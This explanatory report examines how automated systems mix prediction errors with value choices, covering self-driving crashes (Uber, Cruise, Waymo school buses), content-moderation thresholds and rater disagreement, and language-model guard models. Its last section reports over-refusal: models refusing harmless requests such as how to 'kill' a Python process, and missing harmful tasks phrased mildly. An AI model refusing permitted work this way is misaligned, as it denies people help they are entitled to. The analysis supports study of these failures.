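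To test the difference, they simulated 683 traffic scenarios with three planners: one minimized the risk to its own car, one minimized the risk to other road users, and one minimized both. At one junction, the first planner turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the other two waited. Compared with the first planner, the one that minimized both risks increased the risk to its own car by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. The planner that minimized only other people's risk did worst overall because it put its own car in so much danger.

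These results are evidence that values can change how a car drives in ordinary traffic, even if its perception stays the same. But the other vehicles in the simulations didn't react to the driverless car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about its movements. A real car would have to estimate that uncertainty, so even a planner with the right priorities would depend on another prediction.

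### How well software predicts collisions

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested collision predictions for four end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. The researchers used nuScenes, a collection of recorded real-world drives. The cars in the recordings did not follow the planners' paths, so the researchers compared each planned path with the recorded movements of other road users. They counted a collision whenever another road user came within one meter of the car's planned position, so the count includes near misses. By this measure, 7.4–8.1% of plans counted as collisions, depending on the planner. These figures are not crash rates for cars on the road.

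Calculating a collision probability from the planner's own predictions of where others would go worked only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.76 (0.5 is chance). A simpler rule raised an alarm if the most likely predicted path came too close to the planned one. Most of its alarms were correct, but it missed 39–55% of the collisions because the predicted paths were often wrong.

During training, an end-to-end planner receives a penalty, or loss, for plans that come too close to other road users. Xiong and colleagues' own method, RiskMonitor, is a small separate network trained to predict whether a plan would incur this penalty. The best version uses both the planner's internal representations and its predicted paths, and achieved an AUROC of 0.90–0.91 for all four planners.

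RiskMonitor still can't catch most collisions without raising many false alarms. For UniAD, one of the planners, about 81 of every 1,000 plans led to a collision. An alarm set to catch half of those collisions would catch 40 and raise 24 false alarms. One set to catch 70% would catch 57 and raise about 95 false alarms. Across the four planners, RiskMonitor detected 34–54% of dangerous episodes at one false alarm every two minutes of driving, and 71–84% at one every 30 seconds. A car that braked hard that often would be unpleasant to ride in and could cause crashes behind it.

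Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had never detected. A version of RiskMonitor that uses only the internal representations still ranked most of these collisions as riskier than safe plans, so those representations must have retained some trace of the danger. But at a fixed false-alarm rate, it caught a smaller share of them than of the collisions with detected objects. A planner that calculates risk for each detected object can't make up for a missed one by changing its ethical weights, because it has no risk estimate for that object.

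Xiong and colleagues also let the alarms stop the car in simulated emergencies. UniAD crashed in 63.9% of runs without RiskMonitor and in 23.7% with it. The crash rate fell sharply when the obstacle was stationary (from 36.6% to 0.6%) or approached from the side (from 70.0% to 14.8%), but less for fast oncoming traffic (from 85.2% to 55.6%). Every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test doesn't measure the downsides of needless braking in normal traffic.

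All of these figures measure discrimination or the effect of braking, not calibration. Like Qu and colleagues' collision predictor, RiskMonitor was trained with extra weight on collisions, so developers would need to recalibrate its raw scores before comparing them with a threshold based on the relative harms of false alarms and missed collisions.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), was the work of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It includes a timeline of what the software predicted:

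| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
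| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while traveling at 44 mph, and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would cross its lane until 1.2 seconds before it hit her.

The path predictions failed largely because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. It also based its predictions on the typical goals of each class. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Of the four kinds of failure in the previous section, this is closer to a missing category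 than to a miscalibrated probability.

Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

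If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

A correct path prediction would almost certainly have prevented the crash. The car was roughly 108 meters away when it first detected her, and braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. That is about a quarter of the emergency limit, so it would not have triggered the one-second delay. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, braking at about 4 m/s² would have been enough.

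Different priorities might also have saved her, even with the same wrong predictions. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was 20 to 22 meters away, and full braking on that road could have stopped it in about 21 meters. With a short delay in the brakes, it might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped less, because Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up would still have left the car traveling at about 34 mph.

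A simulation by Volvo, which made the car, also suggests that earlier hard braking could have prevented the collision. Volvo's emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

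Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking, but they show that sudden stops could be dangerous. The design was so risky because it reduced false alarms by relying on the operator to handle real emergencies.

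The operator was looking down toward her phone for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against people paying less attention to a system that usually works. It found that all three resulted from the company's inadequate safety culture.

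Uber itself had therefore also misjudged how reliably a person would intervene, an error separate from those in the car's harm model. Better path prediction would have prevented this crash, but Uber would still have been testing unfinished software without a dependable safeguard. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and braked hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision completely.

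### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a legal report and a technical report that Cruise commissioned. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible.

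The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a traffic light. When the light turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where the woman was crossing against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the taxi's lane.

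At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan struck her, the taxi at first kept its speed, then accelerated slightly, and its tracking of her became intermittent. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking immediately would still have avoided her, but the taxi sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

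The software then misclassified the collision as an impact to the side of the taxi, although the front bumper had hit the woman and the left front wheel had run over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds, it began to pull over to the side of the road with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph before its software detected a slipping wheel and stopped it. The maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

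If the software had recognized that someone was under the taxi, the taxi would presumably have stayed put, so the wrong estimate was a direct cause of the dragging. But a more cautious rule could also have kept the taxi still. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane. The taxi should then wait if the probability that someone is underneath is above about 0.1%. The probability was surely higher, since the taxi had just braked for an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already moving.

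Pulling over was meant to be a safety measure, because a stopped car can block traffic or be hit by another vehicle. Cruise had also recently been heavily criticized after its taxis blocked streets and obstructed emergency services, and Koopman suggests that this pressure could have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. The designers probably hadn't adequately considered what could go wrong after a collision, since it seems unlikely that anyone at Cruise thought saving a few seconds was worth the risk of dragging a person. If that is right, the failure was a design error that a different rule could have corrected, rather than a disagreement about values.

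The taxi's earlier behavior fits the prediction-error explanation less well. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that the acceleration was still inconsistent with California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks, and that it left less time to react to anything unexpected. A car that gave more weight to the safety margin would have approached more slowly with the same prediction, and might have been able to stop.

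Koopman also thinks Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. After the crash, Cruise failed to tell the public and some regulators clearly that the taxi had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because of these disclosure failures, which the driving software didn't cause.

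### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

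Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed in December when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its cars were designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

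The software wrongly estimated that the car was obstructing the bus. The rule about keeping out of the way had not caused this behavior before the update, so the new predictions triggered the violations. They could do so only because the software gave that rule priority over staying stopped. Waymo reversed the priority, so that a car should stay stopped for a bus with active signals even if it calculates that it is blocking the way. Correcting either the prediction or the priority would have prevented these violations, which could have happened even if everyone agreed that children's safety matters more than delaying a bus.

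Waymo's response involved a more obvious choice of values. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo on November 24, mentions that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. The district had asked the company to stop driving while students were being picked up and dropped off. Doing so would have reduced service but prevented incidents at those times, whatever the cars predicted. By then, Waymo had already installed the new software in all the affected cars. In January 2026, one of its cars passed another Austin school bus at 7:55 a.m., as students were boarding.

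In that incident, on January 12, the car stopped at first. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The employee made the immediate error, but the car had sent the question because its software couldn't determine the answer.

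If the employee had answered correctly, the car would presumably have stayed stopped. The question was purely factual, so the employee's values probably made no difference. Waymo could have required stronger evidence before letting the car proceed on one answer, though cars would then sometimes have waited needlessly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo, about their remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate what share of interventions go wrong.

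Human drivers make the same error. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses each group encountered, as well as the number of violations. Even a low violation rate would not show that the remaining violations were unavoidable.

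The incidents continued after the recall. The NTSB added one from March 25, 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

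NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents. The January case suggests one reason changing the software's priorities may not have been enough. A rule that the car must stay stopped for a school bus with active signals works only if the software, or the person advising it, recognizes that the signals are active.

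## Content moderation: scores, thresholds and disagreement among raters

Developers train and test content moderation classifiers on people's opinions of posts, because they can rarely check a prediction against what happened, as investigators can with a driverless car. Relying on opinions makes it harder to tell a wrong prediction from a disagreement about values.

### From a score to an action

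Prediction and decision are separate steps on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Another system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The models later learn from the reviewers' decisions.

A platform needs two thresholds to choose between leaving a post up, removing it and sending it to a reviewer. As in the file-deletion example, the expected cost is p × C_fn for leaving the post up and (1 − p) × C_fp for removing it. If reviewers are always right, the cost of a review is C_h whatever p is. The platform should therefore leave the post up if p is below C_h / C_fn, remove it if p is above 1 − C_h / C_fp, and send it to a reviewer if p is in between.

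*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a review. Comments with a 10% to 50% probability of being toxic should then go to a reviewer. A platform without reviewers would remove comments above a single threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. If the loss from a review were more than 0.83, the platform would never use one, because an automatic decision would have a lower expected loss even at 17%, where that loss is highest.

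Moderators can review only a small share of posts. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of choosing them. One sends moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice, and the other sends those the classifier is least certain about, with scores closest to 50%. The researchers trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions, tested them on comments from news sites, and assumed that moderators made no mistakes. The second method consistently worked better.

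Human review improves accuracy only when the classifier would have been wrong. Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of comments and moderators review 10% of them. If the classifier would have got 30% of the reviewed comments wrong, and the moderators correct those errors, the combined accuracy is 92% + 10% × 30% = 95%. But accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. A platform that considers one kind of error worse may need to review comments other than those the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

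### Changing the threshold or changing the model

Suppose a classifier gives 100 of 1,000 posts a score above 0.8, and 90 of these break the rules. Another 100 posts score between 0.5 and 0.8, of which 65 break the rules, and so do 20 of the other 800. If the platform removes everything above 0.5, it takes down 45 harmless posts and misses 20 harmful ones. If it raises the threshold to 0.8, it takes down only 10 harmless posts but misses 85 harmful ones. Raising the threshold doesn't make the classifier any better, and it is a value judgment whether avoiding 35 wrongful removals justifies missing 65 more harmful posts.

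Meta has both raised and lowered its thresholds. After the October 7, 2023 attacks on Israel, it temporarily lowered them for posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says this affected the classifiers for violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. In one of its decisions, the Board says that Meta did this to prioritize safety and removed more content as a result.

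Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% in the region, and later to 25% for posts from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were calibrated, these thresholds would imply that leaving up a harmful post was a quarter as bad as a wrongful removal at 80%, 1.5 times as bad at 40%, and three times as bad at 25%.

A Meta spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that more comments from Palestinians broke the company's rules. That alone wouldn't justify a separate threshold, because a calibrated classifier would already give more of those comments high scores. A lower threshold would make sense if the classifier underestimated violations in Palestinians' comments, or if Meta thought each missed violation in them did more harm.

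In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before removing content. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. He also dropped some rules on topics such as immigration and gender, which changed the definition of a violation rather than the threshold for removal. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) provides a transcript of the video.

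In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said it had since halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of everything people viewed on Facebook. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the time of *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, and violent content on Facebook had risen again, which Meta attributed to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes.

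EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals of hateful content fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta also switched off some automated systems, gave others more information and added layers of review. Some of the drop in hateful-content removals probably reflects the looser rules.

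Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other. Reducing both requires better predictions, which a new model can provide. Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would introduce more advanced AI systems without changing its rules. In early tests, systems that detect adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

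Meta now also publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports more than 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Higher precision alone doesn't show that a classifier has improved. In the example of 1,000 posts, raising the threshold increases precision from 77.5% to 90% with the same classifier.

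Prevalence figures should show the extra misses, but they depend on how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed much of the rise in several categories in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) added that the company would start using AI to measure prevalence. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure for violent content on Facebook was 0.20–0.21%, about twice that of early 2025. Because there were so many changes in measurement and in world events, it isn't clear how much the higher thresholds contributed.

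### How well scores match raters' opinions

A threshold shows a platform's priorities only if the scores are calibrated. Yadav tested the calibration of an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments that Kivlichan and colleagues also used. Each comment comes with the fraction of human raters who called it toxic. Most of the sample deliberately overrepresents comments that divided the raters, but 24,965 comments were drawn at random to represent natural traffic.

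The model was moderately good at ranking comments. Its AUROC was 0.79 when Yadav counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters thought so. A list of toxic words scored 0.71, and a simple classifier trained on the same collection scored 0.91.

The model's calibration was much worse. Its expected calibration error, measured against the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, was 0.25 overall and 0.33 on natural traffic. For comments the model scored at 0.97, that fraction averaged only 0.49. Isotonic recalibration, which adjusts the scores without reversing their order, reduced the error on natural traffic to 0.13. The model was also overconfident on 7,599 comments from a separate hate-speech dataset, with an error of 0.29.

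A raw score of 0.5 corresponded to only about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic. A platform that took the scores literally and set its threshold at 0.5 to remove comments that most people consider toxic would also remove many that about three-quarters of raters found acceptable.

Yadav also compared the model with 14 frontier models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 and Grok. The model's AUROC was 0.83, against 0.84 to 0.91 for the others, and only one of them, GPT-5.6-sol, was significantly better. But the comparison used only 56 comments, and with so few, real differences can easily fail to reach significance. The result therefore doesn't show that the cheap model is as good as the other 13.

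### Disagreement and decision risk

Moderators might want to see the comments that people disagree about, or the ones on which an automatic system is likely to make a serious mistake. Yadav found that these are different comments, and that no single confidence score identifies both.

The obvious measure of the model's uncertainty, how close its score is to 50%, did not help identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most (AUROC 0.46, slightly worse than chance). The model was often confident about comments that split the raters. For example, it gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a score of 0.96, though only 59% of raters had called it toxic.

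Yadav got a better signal by also asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav calculated each answer's entropy, which is highest (1 bit) at a probability of 50% and falls to 0.19 bits at 97%, and averaged the results. This average, which Yadav calls decomposition-spread, is high when the model's probabilities are close to 50% for several of the questions, even if it gives a high probability that the comment is toxic overall. Decomposition-spread identified the most divisive comments with an AUROC of 0.75.

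That advantage may not carry over to other settings. In a sample of 435 comments, the spread had an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the model's ordinary confidence. On the hate-speech dataset, the spread was close to chance, at 0.52. It also didn't help with specialized toxicity classifiers, whose ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement better. The choice of questions mattered too. Asking whether the comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person gave an AUROC of only 0.52.

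The ranking was reversed when the methods were judged by how well they reduced costs. Yadav measured the average cost across different review capacities, using the costs of 5, 1 and 0.5. Sending moderators the comments with scores nearest 50% gave an average of 0.504. Choosing comments by spread gave 0.542, hardly better than choosing at random (0.546). A perfect ordering would have given 0.417.

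Disagreement among raters is a poor guide to which comments to review. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it automatically has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so a review has no benefit. If a sixth of them do, leaving the comment up and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.83, so a review reduces the loss by 0.33. Reviews are therefore most valuable for comments near the 17% threshold.

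Selecting by the model's raw confidence found these comments only by luck. The model was so overconfident that comments with a raw score of 0.5 had an average rater fraction of 0.24, which happens to be near the threshold. After recalibration, choosing the comments nearest 50% was slightly worse than random, at 0.554, while choosing those nearest the threshold matched the original result of 0.504. A platform with recalibrated scores should therefore send moderators the comments for which even the better automatic decision has a high expected loss. If it relies on raw confidence instead, correcting the scores or changing the losses assigned to errors could make its choice of comments worse.

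### Predicting the whole range of opinion

A platform can also train a classifier to predict how raters' opinions will divide, not just which label will be most common. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five raters had graded for cyberbullying. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments. The sample contains only comments that at least three raters considered cyberbullying, so this figure excludes the easy cases. The raters had a rubric with an example of each severity level, so unclear instructions probably don't explain most of the disagreement.

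Training on the most common label discards the disagreement among raters. If three raters choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", the model learns the same answer as if all five had chosen "moderate". Accuracy doesn't reveal this loss. Bisharat and colleagues compared 11 systems, and the five best scored nearly the same at predicting the majority label.

Bisharat and colleagues therefore compared each system's predicted probabilities with the actual split among raters, using a version of the Brier score. They estimated by simulation that even a perfect model would score 0.069 rather than zero, because five raters are only a small sample. If 60% of all possible raters would choose "moderate", five of them might still split four to one.

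| Model | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| After calibration to the raters' split | 0.144 |
| Trained on the split, then calibrated to it | 0.137 |
| Estimated limit | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme, achieved half the possible improvement without any information about how raters had split. Calibrating to the raters' labels brought this to two-thirds, and retraining added only another 3 percentage points. This calibration worked as well with one rater's label per comment as with all five. It fits only 12 parameters to the whole collection, so single labels from thousands of comments provide enough information about how opinions tend to divide.

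Calibration also produced most of the improvement on two smaller tasks, detecting irony and grading abuse, although temperature scaling alone was enough there. For the 487 comments that raters most often graded as severe, retraining gave no benefit after calibration. These are the comments where a platform is most likely to need a reliable estimate.

Calibration improved the model's probabilities overall but didn't help it identify the individual comments that divided raters. The model's uncertainty identified these comments with an AUROC of 0.54, and this stayed near chance after calibration, which agrees with Yadav's result. Using the raters' actual disagreement to choose comments for review didn't help much either. When moderators reviewed 30% of the comments, the model's accuracy on the rest was 77.0% if the selection used only its confidence and 77.2% if it also used the raters' disagreement.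 This measure counts the majority label as correct, so it can't show whether moderators would make better decisions if they saw how opinions were divided.

### What predicts disagreement about harm

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 American raters scored the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues had a language model write requests at 11 levels of harm, then selected mainly borderline ones. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range.

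The content of a request predicted its ratings much better than the rater's background did. Features such as the type of harm and the values involved explained 27% of the variation. Requests related to child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those related to psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

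Some traits also changed how much weight raters gave to a particular harm. For example, political affiliation, ethnicity and sexual orientation affected how strongly raters reacted to child harm. These effects were small but statistically significant, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement is systematic rather than the result of carelessness.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when its examples were that person's ratings of other requests instead of the group's average ratings. With 100 of the person's own ratings, its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points with the group's averages. Some of that gain may come from learning how a person uses the scale, because two people with the same opinion of a request might rate it 60 and 80. But the error was still nearly 20 points, so much of the variation remained hard to predict.

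Raters' backgrounds can affect labels even when the averages look similar. One dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used records whether men and women considered a text ironic. Men said yes 32% of the time and women 30%, but the majority answer among men differed from the majority answer among women on 26% of the texts. Calibration made a model's predictions fit both groups better. Retraining on the split among raters improved the fit a little more, but the model still fitted men's judgments better than women's.

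### Why a rater fraction is not a probability of harm

If 50% of raters call a comment toxic, a classifier can correctly predict that a randomly chosen rater has a 50% chance of doing so. Developers can test whether the classifier is calibrated for this probability, but it isn't the probability that the comment will hurt somebody. Yadav's cost formula treats the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. Yadav acknowledges that this is a modeling choice, and that an even split can reflect conflicting values rather than a 50% chance of a wrong action.

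Suppose raters see a comment that could be a threat or a joke between friends, and each of them calls it toxic if the chance of a real threat seems high enough. Rater i then estimates a probability p_i and has a personal threshold t_i, and the rater fraction is

share of raters for whom p_i ≥ t_i.

The estimates p_i are predictions, while the thresholds t_i depend on how the raters weigh a missed threat against a wrongful removal. The fraction depends on both, and nobody can separate them using the votes alone.

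For instance, all the raters might agree that a comment has a 10% chance of being a real threat rather than a joke. Half of them think that missing a threat is 19 times as bad as removing a joke, so their threshold is 5% and they vote "toxic". The others think it is only 4 times as bad, so their threshold is 20% and they vote "not toxic". The fraction of raters who vote "toxic" is 50%, although they all put the chance of a threat at 10%. If every rater had a threshold of 5%, the fraction would be 100% with the same prediction.

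If a platform treats the fraction of raters who flagged a comment as the probability that it is a threat, it counts the harm of a miss twice. The raters' fear of missing a threat has already raised the fraction, and the platform then applies a threshold that reflects its own view of that harm. A platform that considers a miss 5 times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove a comment only if the chance of a threat is above about 17%. Suppose half the raters flagged a comment that has a 10% chance of being a threat. The platform should leave the comment up, but will remove it if it treats the 50% as the probability.

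An even split can also come from different predictions. If all the raters have a threshold of 20%, but half of them estimate a 5% chance of a threat and the other half 40%, the fraction is again 50%. Information about the relationship between the two people could settle this disagreement, while in the earlier example it would do so only if it moved the shared estimate past one group's threshold. Careless labeling could produce the same split. The gap between the model's score of 0.97 and the raters' 0.49 is therefore a clear error in predicting votes, but not necessarily an equally large error in predicting harm.

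A model can at least keep disagreement among raters visible by reporting it as a separate output. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes a model trained to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much raters would disagree about it. Moderators can set a threshold for disagreement and review any comment above it, even if the model is confident that the comment is toxic. To find out whether raters disagreed about the facts or about what is acceptable, a platform would also need to ask them separately how likely the harm was and how serious it would be.

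## Language models judging whether a request is harmful

An assistant built on a language model has to decide whether to answer each request. Developers train it to refuse harmful ones, and many also add a guard model that labels requests and replies as safe or unsafe. The assistant normally gives no probability of harm, so an observer has to infer its estimate from whether it answers or refuses.

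A guard model usually provides a probability indirectly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain the standard method in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The guard answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and like any language model, it scores each possible next word. Software converts the scores of these two words into probabilities that add up to 1. If "unsafe" scores 2 higher than "safe", the odds of "unsafe" are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

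A guard model can check the request, the reply or both. Checking the reply can catch harmful text even after someone has tricked the assistant into writing it. But neither the guard nor the assistant receives information about what the user does with an answer, so developers train and test them on opinions about whether text is harmful, as they do with content-moderation classifiers.

### Judging by wording

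"How to kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program, but models often refuse to answer it because of the word "kill". Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call this failure consequence-blindness, meaning that the model judges a request by how it sounds instead of by what would happen if the model complied. They argue that the same error leads models to carry out harmful tasks that users describe in mild language.

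Suppose a model adds 3 points for alarming wording and 2 points for a harmful task, and refuses any request that scores at least 2.5 (invented values):

| Wording | Task | Score | Model's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Harmful | 5 | Refuses | Refuse |
| Mild | Harmful | 2 | Answers | Refuse |
| Alarming | Harmless | 3 | Refuses | Answer |
| Mild | Harmless | 0 | Answers | Answer |

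Raising the threshold to 3.5 would prevent only the needless refusal, and lowering it to 1.5 would prevent only the missed harm. Neither a different threshold nor recalibration can prevent both errors, because the model ranks a harmless task in alarming wording above a harmful task in mild wording. Ordinary tests may barely reveal this misranking if most of their harmful requests also sound alarming.

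Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, CB-Bench, of requests on 15 topics, including gene editing, anonymous payments and lockpicking. Each request has a background sentence that makes it sound risky or innocent, and a question that determines whether the task is harmful. The benchmark has 150 requests for each of the four combinations.

Researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Depending on the model, they missed 17% to 84% of harmful tasks in mild wording and refused 5% to 65% of harmless tasks in alarming wording. Models that missed fewer harmful tasks generally refused more harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B missed 68.6% of the harmful tasks and refused 18.5% of the harmless ones, while Llama-3-8B missed 17.9% and refused 64.6%.

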